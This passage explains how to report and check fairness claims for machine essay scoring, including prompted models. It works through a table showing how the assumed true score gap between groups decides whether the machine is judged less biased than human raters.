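To check a claim of fairness, a reader needs to know where the anchor came from and which biases it can detect. An experiment that changed only names, for example, can't rule out a bias against a dialect. A fairness report should state how many people scored each essay, how the programme assigned essays to these raters, what the raters knew about the writers, and how many essays from each group had at least two independent scores. For a prompted model, it should also give the version and the exact prompt, since either can change the scores.

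Evaluators should report each group's result with its sample size and an interval, even for groups too small for a firm conclusion. Casabianca and colleagues note that programmes may otherwise never assess small groups. Evaluators who use an equivalence test should also give the margin and their reason for choosing it.

The evaluator should then repeat the calculation under other plausible anchors. In the example, the human scores show a gap of −0.3 and the machine scores a gap of −0.1. The conclusion that the machine is less biased came from setting the true gap to zero. The table shows the results for other values.

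| Assumed true gap | Human bias | Machine bias | Machine unbiased? | Machine less biased than the raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | No | Yes |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | No | Equally biased |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | No | No |

The machine is less biased than the raters if the true gap is closer to the machine's gap than to theirs, which here means above −0.2. An evaluator with good evidence that the true gap lies between −0.15 and 0 could recommend the machine over the raters without knowing the exact bias of either. If the evidence could not rule out a true gap of −0.3, the evaluator could say that the machine narrows the gap in scores, but not that it makes the scores fairer.
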